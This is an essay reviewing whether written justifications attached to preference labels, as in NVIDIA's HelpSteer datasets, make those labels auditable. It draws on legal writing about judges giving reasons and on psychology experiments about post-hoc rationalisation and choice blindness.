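# Do Written Justifications Make Preference Labels Auditable?

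## What a preference label records and what an audit would need

A preference label records that someone compared two answers to the same prompt and judged one better. The labeller may be a person or another AI system. Developers of language models collect these labels by the tens of thousands because much of what people want from a model, such as a clear explanation or a well-paced story, has no answer key that a program could mark against. Some projects store only the verdict, while others also require a short written justification for the choice. Researchers disagree about whether that justification improves the label or lets an outsider check it.

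### How a label is made and used

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public NVIDIA dataset of 40,476 labelled pairs of answers. Two different language models answered each prompt, all of which came from real users, and three to five labellers judged each pair independently. More than 6,400 people took part. Labellers first rated each answer on its own for qualities such as correctness and clarity, then compared the two by choosing one of seven options: either answer could be slightly better, better or much better, or neither was valid. The scale has no option for a tie. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), which describes an earlier NVIDIA dataset with the same scale, explains that the team forced a choice so that labellers would look harder at small differences.

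The team converted the options to numbers from −3 (first answer much better) to +3 (second answer much better). They dropped every pair that any labeller had called invalid. For each remaining pair, they kept the three scores closest to one another and discarded the pair if those three spanned more than two points. For example, a pair with scores of −3, −1, 2 and 3 would be discarded, because the closest three, −1, 2 and 3, span four points. The label for each pair still left was the rounded average of its three scores.

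A reward model, which is a second model trained to predict such verdicts, learns from the result. It assigns a number r to any answer y to a prompt x, and training adjusts it to reduce this quantity, named Bradley-Terry after a statistical model of paired comparisons:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected) )

Here σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the reward model scores the chosen answer one point higher than the rejected one, the loss is about 0.31; if it scores it one point lower, the loss is about 1.31. NVIDIA's preferred version multiplies the loss by the strength of the preference, so the same mistake on a "much better" pair produces three times the loss. The reward model then scores new answers from the language model that the developer wants to improve, and further training makes that model more likely to produce high-scoring answers. A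 wrong label therefore affects the language model only indirectly, as one small influence among tens of thousands on the reward model.

The formula does not include the labeller's reasons. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.helpsteer3* (2025) prepares the dataset for a related method that trains the language model directly on the pairs. The code uses the overall score to determine which answer won, then passes on only the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. It also drops the justifications, along with the individual scores.

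### Why a bare label cannot be checked

Suppose the record for a pair of answers holds only a +1, meaning that the second answer is slightly better. NVIDIA told its labellers to put helpfulness and correctness first and to consider length only when the answers were otherwise equal, in which case they were to mark the shorter one as slightly better. So the +1 could come from someone who found a small factual error in the first answer, someone who found no difference and went by length, or someone who clicked without reading. The first two followed the instructions, but a reader who has only the number cannot tell them from the third, because the record doesn't show what the labeller noticed, which standard they applied, or whether they took any care.

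Projects that collect labels without written justifications have to rely on signs they can observe in users' behavior. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) introduced 6,858 comparisons of AI-built websites, on which real users had voted without giving reasons, and kept only the votes of users who had spent between one and ten minutes with the sites. This filter excludes instant votes but doesn't show what the users were looking at.

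Agreement between labellers, the other usual sign, is weaker than it looks. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the raw scores agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.489 (kappa measures agreement corrected for chance; 1 is perfect). Kappa rose to 0.878 after Wang and colleagues removed outlying scores, widely split pairs and pairs that averaged out to zero. Much of that rise comes from deleting disagreements, and three people can share a mistake. Bare labels can also reveal a possible problem without revealing which labels it affects. Labellers in that dataset preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggested that stronger models happened to supply more of the second answers, or that people favour what they read last, but they could not tell which, and no one could identify from the file which labels reading order had changed.

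### The forms a justification takes

*Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) reviews 65 datasets of written explanations and sorts the explanations into three kinds. Highlights are passages copied from the material being labeled, ideally short and sufficient to support the label alone. Free text is ordinary prose, which can bring in knowledge from outside the material. Structured explanations are written in natural language but under constraints, such as a chain of separate facts. In one example, the sentence "A white race dog wearing the number eight runs on the track" is paired with the claim that the dog runs around his yard, and the pair is labeled "contradiction". A highlight would mark words in the two sentences, while the free-text explanation adds the fact that a race track is not usually in someone's yard.

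Labellers can't highlight what an answer left out, and omissions are a common reason for preferring the other answer. Most projects ask for prose. Structured justifications are usually lists of separate reasons, sometimes picked from a menu. In *Multi-Agent Synergy-Driven Iterative Visual Narrative Synthesis* (2025), which deals with machine-made slide presentations, professionals had to write one to three sentences and tick up to three reasons from a prepared list. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) is unusually explicit about what the prose is for. Its 16 labellers recorded their dominant reason in one to three sentences, which the researchers used "solely for downstream auditing and quality control, not for training".

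HelpSteer3-Preference asked labellers to justify their preferences in 10 to 50 words of prose. They could use a search engine but no AI tools. They had to avoid the first person, lists and vague statements, and open with a fixed sentence saying which response was better and by how much. Wang and colleagues also told them to leave out the links they had used for fact-checking. These rules are mostly meant to keep the format uniform, but they also affect an audit. Because the verdict always comes first, an auditor can't tell from the order of the text whether the labeller reached it before or after the reasons. Without the links, an auditor who doubts a factual point has to repeat the search.

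More importantly, every step of the published filtering described above (invalid marks, the closest three, the two-point spread, the average) uses only the scores, not the written justifications. A sample record in the dataset card, NVIDIA's *HelpSteer 3*, shows the consequence. It compares two programs written for a small text-encryption exercise. Three labellers prefer the first program, with scores of −1, −3 and −2. The scores are within two points of each other, so the pair passes with a label of −2. The justifications are less consistent. One labeller calls the first program a complete solution, another writes that it needs some improvements, and the third writes that the second program missed part of the requirement without naming the part.

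Wang and colleagues gave labellers little guidance on how to write justifications for HelpSteer2-Preference, the earlier dataset. Its justifications average 483 characters, against 215 in its successor, and 67.7% of them contain a word connected with correctness, against 49.4% of the newer ones. Length did not guarantee an argument, though, and only 53% of the full texts contain the word "because". Some labellers even wrote that the two answers were equal, although the form required them to pick a winner, a mismatch an auditor would want to follow up. The team excluded these texts if they lacked a sentence naming the better answer. To get one representative text per pair, it then drew at random from the labellers whose score matched the final label, without using the texts to change any scores.

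### A pair of advertisements

This report uses one small example from HelpSteer3 throughout. A user asks for "powerful ads" for something called Tips, based on the idea of playing your game in advance to relieve stress, and adds "count limit 100". Answer A offers four slogans, each ending in two hashtags. Answer B offers three labelled options under a heading that describes them as ads of fewer than 100 characters. The human preference label is for B.

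Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, a paper from the Qwen team at Alibaba, list four reasons drawn from what the human labellers wrote:

| | Stated reason | Counts against |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | A never mentions the product name, Tips; B does | A |
| R2 | A uses hashtags, which are inappropriate in advertisements | A |
| R3 | A breaks the 100-character limit once hashtags count; B stays under it | A |
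| R4 | B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | B |

(Two AI judges given the same pair also chose B, on very different grounds.)

A second reader can examine each of these reasons. R1 is quick to confirm. R3 takes a little longer, since three of A's four slogans are 105 to 120 characters long with hashtags, but all four fit the limit without them. The user never said whether the limit meant characters or words, or whether it applied to each ad or to all of them together. R3 therefore holds on one reading of the request, and the stated reason reveals that reading, which the label alone could not. R2 combines an observation anyone can confirm with a standard that a social-media manager might reject. R4 counts against the winner, and a reader who thinks "play in advance" was the main part of the request could use it to argue for the opposite label.

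To make the list for each pair, Wang and colleagues of the Qwen team pooled several labellers' texts, including their longer comments on the individual answers, and had the language model GPT-5 split them into separate points. GPT-5 was not supposed to add judgments of its own, but it could use details from the answers to make a vague remark concrete. It also dropped subjective statements and remarks that contradicted each other. The researchers inspected 93 cases by hand and found the points true to the originals. Still, each list combines several people's views and omits the contradictions that an auditor might most want to see.

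### Faithful, plausible and auditable

All four reasons could be true of the advertisements and yet have had nothing to do with the choice. A labeller might have liked B's neat layout within a second or two, picked B, and then looked for more respectable reasons. The standard terms for this distinction come from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), where an explanation is plausible if people find it convincing and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning that led to the decision. They were writing about AI models, but the distinction also applies to people, since someone reading the file can't inspect a labeller's reasoning any more than a model's.

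Their most useful warning is that human readers cannot certify an explanation's faithfulness by judging how good it seems, because that judgment measures plausibility. They also say faithfulness is a matter of degree, since any short explanation leaves something out. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) keeps both definitions and adds that a check on an explanation is useful only if the explanation could fail it. A justification filed with a label does not include such a check. For the advertisements, the check would mean changing what the reason refers to, by adding the name Tips to A's slogans and removing the hashtags, and then seeing whether the same labeller still prefers B.

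A label is auditable if an outsider with only the record can tell whether the label was properly made and, if not, have it corrected. Whether written justifications make labels auditable depends on three separate questions.

**Does having to write change the label?** Having to explain a label might make labellers read more carefully, which would be useful even if nobody read the explanations. Wang and colleagues on the Qwen team assert that it does, citing the two HelpSteer papers. Those datasets are poor evidence because every labeller had to write, so there is no comparison group. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA credit the high agreement in HelpSteer3-Preference to strict recruitment, quality control and filtering. Settling the question requires an experiment in which comparable labellers judge the same material with and without having to explain their labels.

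A written justification is faithful if it describes what produced the label. Faithfulness matters most to anyone who wants to know why a labeller chose as they did, for instance whether hashtags or neatness drove the labels in a whole batch.

A written justification can help a second reader find a wrong label even if it doesn't faithfully describe how the label was chosen. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to spot the errors, though they would learn nothing from the highlights about how the system decides. Similarly, a second reader can test R3 by counting characters, whether or not anyone counted before choosing. Faithfulness is also not enough to make a label checkable, because "it just felt friendlier" gives a second reader almost nothing to test even when it is perfectly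 faithful.

The encryption exercise shows that checking a written reason can expose a labeller's error without settling whether the preference label is right. In a comment accompanying a separate rating of the first program alone, one labeller complained that it failed to reverse the order of the words and did not enforce the 20-word limit. The code, printed in NVIDIA's dataset card, does both. Anyone who reads JavaScript can catch this error, which a numerical rating alone would not have revealed. But the preference for the first program may well be right, because the second program skips the step of inserting extra letters. Refuting a stated reason is grounds to re-examine the label, but the reader still has to compare the two answers to know whether it should change.

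## The case that a duty to give reasons disciplines the decision

Judges and government officials have long had to write down their reasons, and many legal scholars hold that this duty improves the decision itself, even if nobody later finds a mistake in the text. In *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, Katz and Zamir (2025) suggest that the improvement could come from the work of writing and from accountability to readers. The difference matters for labelling because a project can easily require labellers to write justifications that nobody reads.

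### Slowing the decider down

The idea that a formality makes people think comes from contract law. In 1941 the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller published "Consideration and Form", an article on why courts enforce some promises and not others. *From the Will Theory to the Principle of Private Autonomy* (Kennedy, 2000) explains that the doctrine of consideration generally made a promise binding only if the other side gave something up in exchange, so courts enforced bargains but not promises to make gifts. One defence of the rule was that people promise gifts on impulse. In a passage reprinted in Open Casebook's *Formalism in Our Law of Contracts*, Fuller explains that a ceremony, such as putting the promise under seal, removes objections of this kind.

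Fuller called this the cautionary function of formality. CALI's *Bargain or Gift?*, a chapter of a contracts textbook, lists it with others, including an evidentiary function, which is to leave proof that an agreement exists. The two functions are independent, since a seal makes the signer pause even if the document later burns. A written justification could likewise make a labeller more careful without being much use to an auditor, or the reverse.

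Liu (2016), in *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior*, extends Fuller's idea from people who make promises to people who decide cases. Liu argues that a formal requirement prompts slow, deliberate thinking, which can restrain a quick emotional response.

Choosing between two answers takes one click, and a labeller paid by the item earns more by clicking quickly. Suppose a labeller clicks at random on the pair of advertisements for Tips, lands on B, and then has to justify the choice in writing. To write that A never mentions the product name (R1), they have to read the request and both answers. By then they have done most of the work that clicking at random was supposed to save, so they gain little by cheating.

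This is a good argument about labellers who don't read the answers, but a weaker one about labellers who read them without weighing their merits. Someone who picked A at random could just as easily have written that B leaves out the idea of playing in advance (R4). Most answers have some merit, and finding one merit is quicker than deciding which of several matters most.

The argument also assumes that the reason has to be specific. "B is clearer and more complete" fits almost any pair of responses and takes no effort to write. Similarly, in *A Theory of Judicial Candor*, Fallon imagines a judge who writes only that the plaintiff wins because of *Marbury v. Madison*, a landmark 1803 case, without explaining why it settles the matter. NVIDIA's ban on vague statements in HelpSteer3 was aimed at reasons like these, though such a ban only works if someone enforces it.

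### Conclusions that won't write

American judges say "it won't write" about a conclusion that seemed right until they tried to defend it on paper. *Writing, Cognition, and the Nature of the Judicial Function* (Oldfather, 2008) collects several accounts of this. Judge Alvin Rubin described reading the briefs, studying the record and deciding whether to affirm or reverse, only to find that no professionally acceptable opinion would reach the chosen result. According to Judge Richard Posner, reasoning that felt sound can look "half-baked" on the page, partly because writers who reread their own words start to wonder how an audience would react.

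This claim is stronger than Fuller's. A seal makes the signer pause but gives them no new information, whereas a judge who tries to write out an argument may discover that a step is missing. A labeller might prefer A for its livelier slogans, then start to explain why A suits the request better and notice that the name Tips is missing.

A labeller who finds, while writing, that the reasons don't support the label can improve it only if it can still be changed, so a form that locks the score before the text box opens loses this benefit. A judge who can't write an opinion that justifies a ruling can rule the other way or look for different grounds, but the HelpSteer2-Preference labellers who wrote that two answers were equal had no option to rate them as equal.

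A duty to give reasons disciplines a decision only if the person who decides also writes the reasons. Posner thinks that writing links the unconscious to the pen, and that a judge who leaves the writing to others loses that link. Oldfather notes that most judges are now more likely to edit opinions drafted by their law clerks than to write their own. In a 2004 case, an appeals court harshly criticized a trial judge for adopting an opinion prepared by one of the parties. A labeller who asks a chatbot to explain a choice they have already made is in much the same position as these judges. The explanation may be accurate and specific, but the labeller has not tested the choice by having to explain it, which is a good reason for HelpSteer3's rule against AI tools.

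Oldfather thinks that writing helps in some cases but not in others. In easy cases it changes nothing. If a convicted defendant argues only that the jury should not have believed the main prosecution witness, the appeal fails because the law leaves credibility to the jury, and the judge would give the same reason without having to write an opinion. In many other cases, writing helps the judge understand the law or the dispute better. But Oldfather, drawing on psychological experiments far removed from court cases, argues that writing can also make some decisions worse, because the judge gives too much weight to whatever is easy to put into words. This is likely to affect judgments that depend on many details at once, such as whether a piece of evidence would prejudice a jury far more than it would inform it. A judge misled in this way may also be more confident, since nearly everyone in the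 profession believes that writing improves thought.

All these cases also occur in labelling. A labeller can see that an answer is in the wrong language without writing a justification. When there is a character limit, a labeller who stops to count will judge better. But if one slogan is better because of its rhythm, a labeller who has to explain the choice may mark the other down for its hashtags, which are much easier to mention. This last problem could affect a large share of preference labels.

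### Reasons that other people can check

The accountability argument depends on someone reading the reasons, or at least on the prospect that someone might. Mashaw (2007), in *Reasoned Administration*, surveys why American and European Union law require officials to give reasons, and finds that courts mostly treat reasons as a tool of oversight. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a case about welfare benefits, the US Supreme Court held that the official should state reasons and indicate the evidence, though not in a full opinion, to show that the decision rested on the legal rules and the evidence from the hearing. In *Heylens*, the European Court of Justice was concerned with the person refused, who needs the reasons to decide whether there is any point in going to court.

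Written reasons also make review more practical. McGowan, an American appeals judge, wrote that judges reviewing a regulation should not have to search the whole record to find out what the main issues were and how the agency had resolved them. An auditor who has only scores for tens of thousands of labels has the same problem, because they would have to redo each comparison to find the doubtful ones. If the labels come with reasons, the auditor can skim those, stop at a doubtful one such as R3, and reopen that label.

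Reviewers can also look for what the reasons leave out. In *State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court rejected an agency's decision to rescind a vehicle-safety rule, because the agency had not discussed amending it instead. An auditor could similarly ask why nobody who preferred B addressed the missing theme of playing in advance. But HelpSteer3 limited its labellers to 50 words, so an omission may only mean that they ran out of room.

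Courts also care about when an official wrote the reasons. In the *Overton Park* case (1971), the Secretary of Transportation had chosen a highway route without recording why, and later offered sworn statements explaining the choice. The Supreme Court refused to base its review on them, calling them "'post hoc' rationalizations". Under an older decision, however, if an official does record reasons at the time, judges normally don't inquire further into the official's thinking unless there are signs of corruption or bad faith. So American courts insist on reasons from the time of the decision, then mostly trust that these were the real ones. The requirement can still discipline the decision, since officials who must produce a defensible record have a motive to make a defensible decision.

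Staszewski (2009), in *Reason-Giving and Accountability*, argues that the duty also narrows officials' options before they decide. They have to defend a policy on grounds that citizens with different interests could reasonably accept, which makes it harder to favour one group for its own sake. Stating a reason also commits them to treating similar cases alike. For labellers, the project's instructions set the acceptable grounds. A labeller who has to justify a choice by the answer's helpfulness and correctness can't write that the longer answer bored them. They can still choose on that basis and write something else, but they have to find an acceptable reason that fits the two answers, and sometimes there won't be one.

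People may behave differently if they expect someone to read their reasons. Psychologists whose work Staszewski cites use "accountability" for the expectation that one may have to justify oneself to others, and they consider even a contemptuous glance a sufficient penalty. A labeller who knows that a supervisor samples the justifications may want to avoid such disapproval, and perhaps removal from the project. According to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, Stiglitz's experiments suggest that giving public reasons improves decisions, especially when the decider expects a review. Legal "realists" have long doubted that public reasons do much good, as Stiglitz notes in *Bureaucratic Reasoning*.

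### Where a labeller differs from a judge

A higher court may reverse a judge who writes a bad opinion. Labellers have no equivalent of an appeal court, and under HelpSteer3's filtering rules even a very bad justification could not get a label removed from the dataset.

Preference labelling also has no parties. In a lawsuit, each side puts its best arguments to the judge before the decision, and the loser then has a strong motive to search the judge's reasons for mistakes. Nobody represents answer A, so the labeller has to think of the case for it unaided, and if they don't, nobody is hurt visibly enough to complain. The ground for giving reasons that Mashaw considers most fundamental is missing too, because nobody is subject to a preference label as people are subject to officials. He argues that officials who exercise power over people without explanation treat them as objects, not as rational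 citizens.

Judges sign opinions that other lawyers may cite for decades, whereas a labeller's few sentences often stay inside the company that paid for them. Publicly releasing a dataset does not guarantee that anyone will read its justifications individually.

A labeller also has only a few minutes for each pair, and judges with so little time don't write reasons either. They rule on evidence on the spot during a trial, and Oldfather accepts that written explanations would make trials exceedingly cumbersome. A preference label looks more like these quick rulings than like the appeal judgments on which the case for writing mostly rests, both in the time available and in the stakes of any single decision.

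A project can supply some of what is missing by paying a second reader to sample the justifications, send poor ones back and reopen doubtful labels. Without arrangements like these, only the effects of writing itself carry over, and Oldfather expects those to fail for some kinds of decision.

### Silence and short reasons

Many legal decisions come without an explanation. Juries return verdicts without giving reasons, and the US Supreme Court can refuse to hear a case without saying why. According to Oldfather, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit disposed of roughly 60% of its cases between 1989 and 1996 by summary order, often a single sentence. One trial judge defended brevity by saying "we were elected to make decisions, not explain them."

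Workload accounts for much of this. New cases in the federal appeals courts rose from 3,899 in 1960 to 60,661 in 2003. But judges are selective about which cases they leave unexplained. The Third Circuit's rules allowed a bare order when the panel unanimously upheld the earlier decision and thought a written opinion would have no value as precedent. Judge Robert Keeton advised trial judges to write only when the issue was close and they needed to explain why they had rejected the loser's arguments. A labelling project could similarly ask for reasons only where its labellers disagree. That would save a lot of writing, but the project would never examine pairs on which three labellers had made the same mistake. The approach also faces a problem that Oldfather raises about judges, who may think a case is easy until they begin to write it up.

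Juries don't fit this pattern, because they also decide close cases. Oldfather suggests that untrained people may be especially prone to distort their impressions by explaining them, and that this could be why the law requires a judge sitting without a jury to make findings of fact but doesn't require jurors to explain their verdicts. If that is right, a project would do better to ask for reasons from specialists judging code than from casual users judging jokes.

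Mathilde Cohen, another legal scholar, argues that judges sometimes have good grounds for not giving reasons. *Within the Sound of Silence*, an article prompted by the Supreme Court's growing use of unexplained orders, similarly argues that giving reasons can conflict with other values on which the legal process rests. Cohen's study of French immigration courts also concludes that giving reasons can rarely guarantee any predetermined benefit. How far reasons empower the people who receive them depends on how judges think of the task, which depends on how the court is organised. Likewise, labellers who see the text box as just another field to fill in will probably write perfunctory reasons, whatever their instructions.

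Decision-makers who expect scrutiny may also protect themselves by writing less. China Justice Observer's *Chinese Judges Learning How to Write Reasons for Judgment* (2019) reports that many Chinese judges wrote as little as possible because a longer judgment made it easier for the parties and the appeal court to find mistakes. Many judgments were two or three pages long and consisted mostly of excerpts from the pleadings and a list of evidence. Some judges copied the text of similar cases and changed little more than the names and sums of money. But the article also reports that some judges cared little about quality because hardly anyone except the parties would see the result. In 2018 China's Supreme People's Court issued guidance on how to write reasons, with plans to promote good judgments as models and publicly criticise poor ones.

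Labellers could easily learn to give vague reasons if supervisors penalise false statements but let vague ones pass. A labeller could then safely write that response B follows the instructions better and leave out the character count, which an auditor could have checked. A minimum length would mostly produce padding. To get useful reasons, a project would have to penalise vague ones at least as severely as false ones.

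## The case that people write their reasons after the fact

Some of the best-known doubts about written reasons came from American judges. In a 1929 article, Joseph Hutcheson, a federal judge in Texas, described studying all the material in a difficult case and then waiting for a "hunch" about the right result. He wrote the opinion later to justify the hunch. Jerome Frank, a lawyer who later became an appeals judge, argued in *Law and the Modern Mind* (1930) that judges mostly think as other people do, starting from a tentative conclusion and looking for premises to support it.

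### The hunch and the opinion

Both men belonged to the legal realist movement. Strohmaier and de Jong (2023), in *Moral character judgments and motivated cognition in legal reasoning*, use the philosopher Brian Leiter's words to summarise the movement's claim that judges decide mainly by what seems fair on the facts, and that the legal rules in their opinions are "post-hoc rationalizations".

Hutcheson thought that good judges study a case carefully and then rely on a trained hunch. On this view, a ruling can be right even if the opinion misdescribes how the judge reached it. The same could be true of a labeller's quick preference for advertisement B.

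Judge Posner, who valued writing as a test of a conclusion, gave a more realist account of judging when he retired in 2017. *Motivated reasoning in the field* (Lu and Chen, 2025) quotes at length an interview in which he recommended forgetting about the law at first and asking what a sensible resolution would be. Only then should a judge check whether a precedent stands in the way, and he said such precedents are "often extremely easy to get around". The two accounts are compatible, since a judge can decide first and still abandon the occasional conclusion that he can't justify in writing. But if most obstacles are easy to get around, few conclusions will fail that test. Similarly, having to write a reason restrains a labeller only if bad choices are noticeably harder to defend than good ones.

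Lu and Chen looked for signs that judges write their reasons after the fact in 318,474 opinions from the US federal appeals courts between 1891 and 2013. They trained a program to predict a judge's political party from the prose. These courts assign cases roughly at random, so if politics played no part, the program should do no better than chance. It did better, by a margin that grew over time, while the choice of precedents was much less predictive of party. Lu and Chen take this as evidence of motivated reasoning, in which a preferred conclusion unconsciously steers how someone reads the evidence. But judges from the two parties may sincerely hold different views of the law and reason from those views to a result, and the program's accuracy doesn't show whether the reasons or the result came first.

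### Reasoning as persuasion

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber offer a general theory of why people would reach a conclusion first and find reasons for it afterwards. In a 2011 article, "Why Do Humans Reason?", and a later book, *The Enigma of Reason*, they argue that reasoning evolved mainly to help people persuade others and judge others' attempts at persuasion. This would explain why people look for points in favour of what they already believe, which helps them win arguments but gets in the way of finding the truth. The theory also explains why people's first reasons are often weak, since a speaker in conversation can improve them when somebody objects.

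If Mercier and Sperber are right, a labeller who has already clicked B, with nobody there to object, will search for points in B's favour and stop at the first one that should satisfy a reader. They would quickly find the missing product name (R1) and have little reason to go on to B's missing theme (R4). Mercier and Sperber expect more of readers, because they think people judge other people's arguments more strictly than their own. But a claim about what reasoning evolved to do can't establish how any particular justification came about. That takes experiments in which the researcher knows what influenced the choice.

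### Causes that people don't mention

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reports the classic experiments of this kind. In one, Nisbett and Wilson posed as consumer researchers, laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings, and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality and why. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, yet nobody gave position as a reason. When asked directly whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

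NVIDIA's labellers for HelpSteer2-Preference also chose the second answer somewhat more often than the first. If reading order swayed some of them, the stocking experiment suggests they would have given clarity or completeness as their reason and believed it was the real one.

In another experiment, 81 students memorised word pairs, including "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. The researchers meant this pair to prompt the answer "Tide". Across eight such cues, memorising the pairs raised the average share of students who gave the intended answer from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it.

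People also credited things that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a baby drowns, and cut a description of the baby's messy crib from some copies. The cut made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the extract, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the extract's impact.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a choice by working out what would plausibly lead someone to make it, not by remembering how they made it. If so, a stranger should be able to produce the same explanations. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having participants read a long file on a woman applying for a job as a crisis counsellor. Versions of the file differed in five details, such as whether she was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee during the interview.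 Participants rated her and then reported how much each detail had influenced them. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such details would influence a rating. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

| Rating | Participants' reports and the details' real effects | Participants' reports and strangers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
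| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Participants knew what had shaped their ratings of intelligence, where everyone knows that grades should count, but did not know what had shaped their other ratings. In both cases, their reports closely matched the strangers' guesses, so even an accurate explanation may not come from self-knowledge. Anyone who knew that B had won could have looked at the two advertisements and written R1, so R1 is weak evidence that the missing name decided that labeller's choice.

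### Defending a choice that someone else made

The stocking experiment shows that position influenced the group, but it can't show that any particular shopper gave a false reason. In *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) complain that nobody had built a research programme on Nisbett and Wilson's famous article, and present their own method, choice blindness, as the remedy.

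In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), 120 people looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the face they found more attractive in each pair. On some trials, the experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons. In three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected instead.

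Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including swaps they mentioned in an interview afterwards, the figure was at most 26%. They missed swaps between very different faces as often as swaps between similar ones. When they missed a swap, they explained why they had picked a face they had just turned down. Independent raters compared these explanations with ones for real choices and found no difference in detail, emotion or confidence. Some explanations must have been invented, because they cited a feature that only the substituted face had.

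Other reasons did not fit the photograph the person was holding. One participant holding a picture of a solemn woman said they had chosen her because she smiled, which was true of the woman they had actually chosen. Johansson and colleagues count such answers as truthful reports about the original choice, unaffected by the trick.

One objection is that people noticed the swaps but were too polite to say so. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that the interviews had ruled this out, but later work makes the objection harder to dismiss. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, a Singaporean replication with 32 participants, people spoke up on 16.9% of swaps, close to the original rate. When the researchers then asked whether there had been any problems, the share of participants who had reported at least one swap doubled from 37.5%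 to 75%. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) measured people's pupils to look for swaps that they registered but didn't report. Detection also depends on the faces shown. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 participants detected 34% of swaps between neutral faces and 18% between sad ones.

If people notice the mismatch but say nothing, an auditor is hardly better off than if they hadn't noticed, because either way the record contains a confident defence of something they did not choose.

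### The same trick on preference labels

Labelling is very close to choosing between two photographs and then explaining the choice, and Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the same trick on labellers. Fifty workers from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants, each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers from a public Anthropic dataset. After some of the choices, a new page showed one answer, labelled as the worker's choice, and asked the worker to justify it. On four trials per worker, the page showed the answer the worker had rejected.

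Workers objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 workers objected to none of their four. One pair of answers explained why people call Lucifer the morning star. The worker chose the answer that explained the link with the planet Venus. The page then displayed the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the sun and moon. The worker praised this as "specific and accurate information".

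Wu also had AI raters trace what each justification was about, and then checked the results by hand:

| What the worker wrote | Share of 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| Objected to the swap | 9% |
| Described the answer they had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Described the substituted answer | 21% |
| Only general praise, such as "Good response. I like it" | 35.5% |

This is the most direct evidence for the sceptical view of labelling, and it is more mixed than the 9% suggests. Clear inventions like the one about Lucifer make up about a fifth of the total. A larger group wrote about the answer they had picked, although the screen showed a different one. They evidently remembered something about it, but that doesn't prove that what they remembered was the reason for their choice. The largest group wrote justifications vague enough to fit either answer, which aren't evidence of invention but also give an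 auditor nothing to check.

Wu presents the undetected swaps as a threat to the labels, and trained reward models on deliberately reversed labels to measure the damage. The experiment doesn't support going that far, because the workers' clicks recorded their real choices before any swap took place, and in an ordinary project nothing swaps the answers between the click and the text box. The experiment does undermine the idea that a fluent justification confirms the label beside it.

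The setting also made it easier than usual to invent reasons. The justification page hid the rejected answer, whereas many professional labelling tools show both, as Wu acknowledges. And the workers may not have cared much about these pairs. They agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

### Rules as a source of respectable reasons

People in these experiments had no rules to follow when they explained themselves. Judges and labellers with a page of instructions do have rules, and these could either restrain a biased decision or supply material for defending it.

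Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, ran experiments with serving Chinese judges. Like earlier researchers, they found that facts with no legal relevance could sway judges. They then examined how the judges justified the results. The judges stretched legal standards and concepts, argued that a law did or did not apply, found or denied that one event had caused another, and drew different conclusions from the same facts. All of these are ordinary legal moves, so nothing in such an opinion would look out of place. An experimenter can expose the bias by comparing judges who saw different versions of a case, but someone reading a single opinion has nothing to compare it with. Liu and Li conclude that elaborate reasons do not guarantee transparency. (Liu has run separate experiments on whether having to write reasons changes the decision.)

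Strohmaier and de Jong describe two experiments by the legal scholar Avani Sood that show how a rule can shape the reasons people give. In one, participants read about a case in which the police found drugs during an illegal search. American courts exclude such evidence unless the police would inevitably have found it lawfully. Some participants read that the defendant sold marijuana to dying cancer patients, and others that he sold heroin to high-school students. The search was equally illegal in both versions, but the heroin group was more inclined to admit the evidence, on the ground that the police would have found it anyway.

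The other experiment, which Sood ran with John Darley, was about a man who went to a supermarket naked. Earlier tests had shown that people thought this harmed nobody but still wanted to punish it. The researchers told half the participants that the law may punish only harmful behavior. Both groups were equally willing to punish the man, but the group told about the rule reported more harm.

That result casts doubt on using word counts in justifications to infer why labellers chose a response. Most HelpSteer2-Preference justifications mention correctness, which NVIDIA had told labellers to prioritise. Correctness may have decided those labels, but if people find harm when a rule requires it, labellers may well find errors when their instructions reward finding them. The word counts would look the same in either case.

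Writing a one-sided defence may also strengthen the preference behind it. Strohmaier and de Jong report experiments by David Melnikoff and Nina Strohminger in which arguing for one side of a case shifted people's real beliefs about it, even among professional lawyers trying to stay objective. A labeller who praises B in writing before rating how much better it is could move from "slightly better" to "better" for the same reason.

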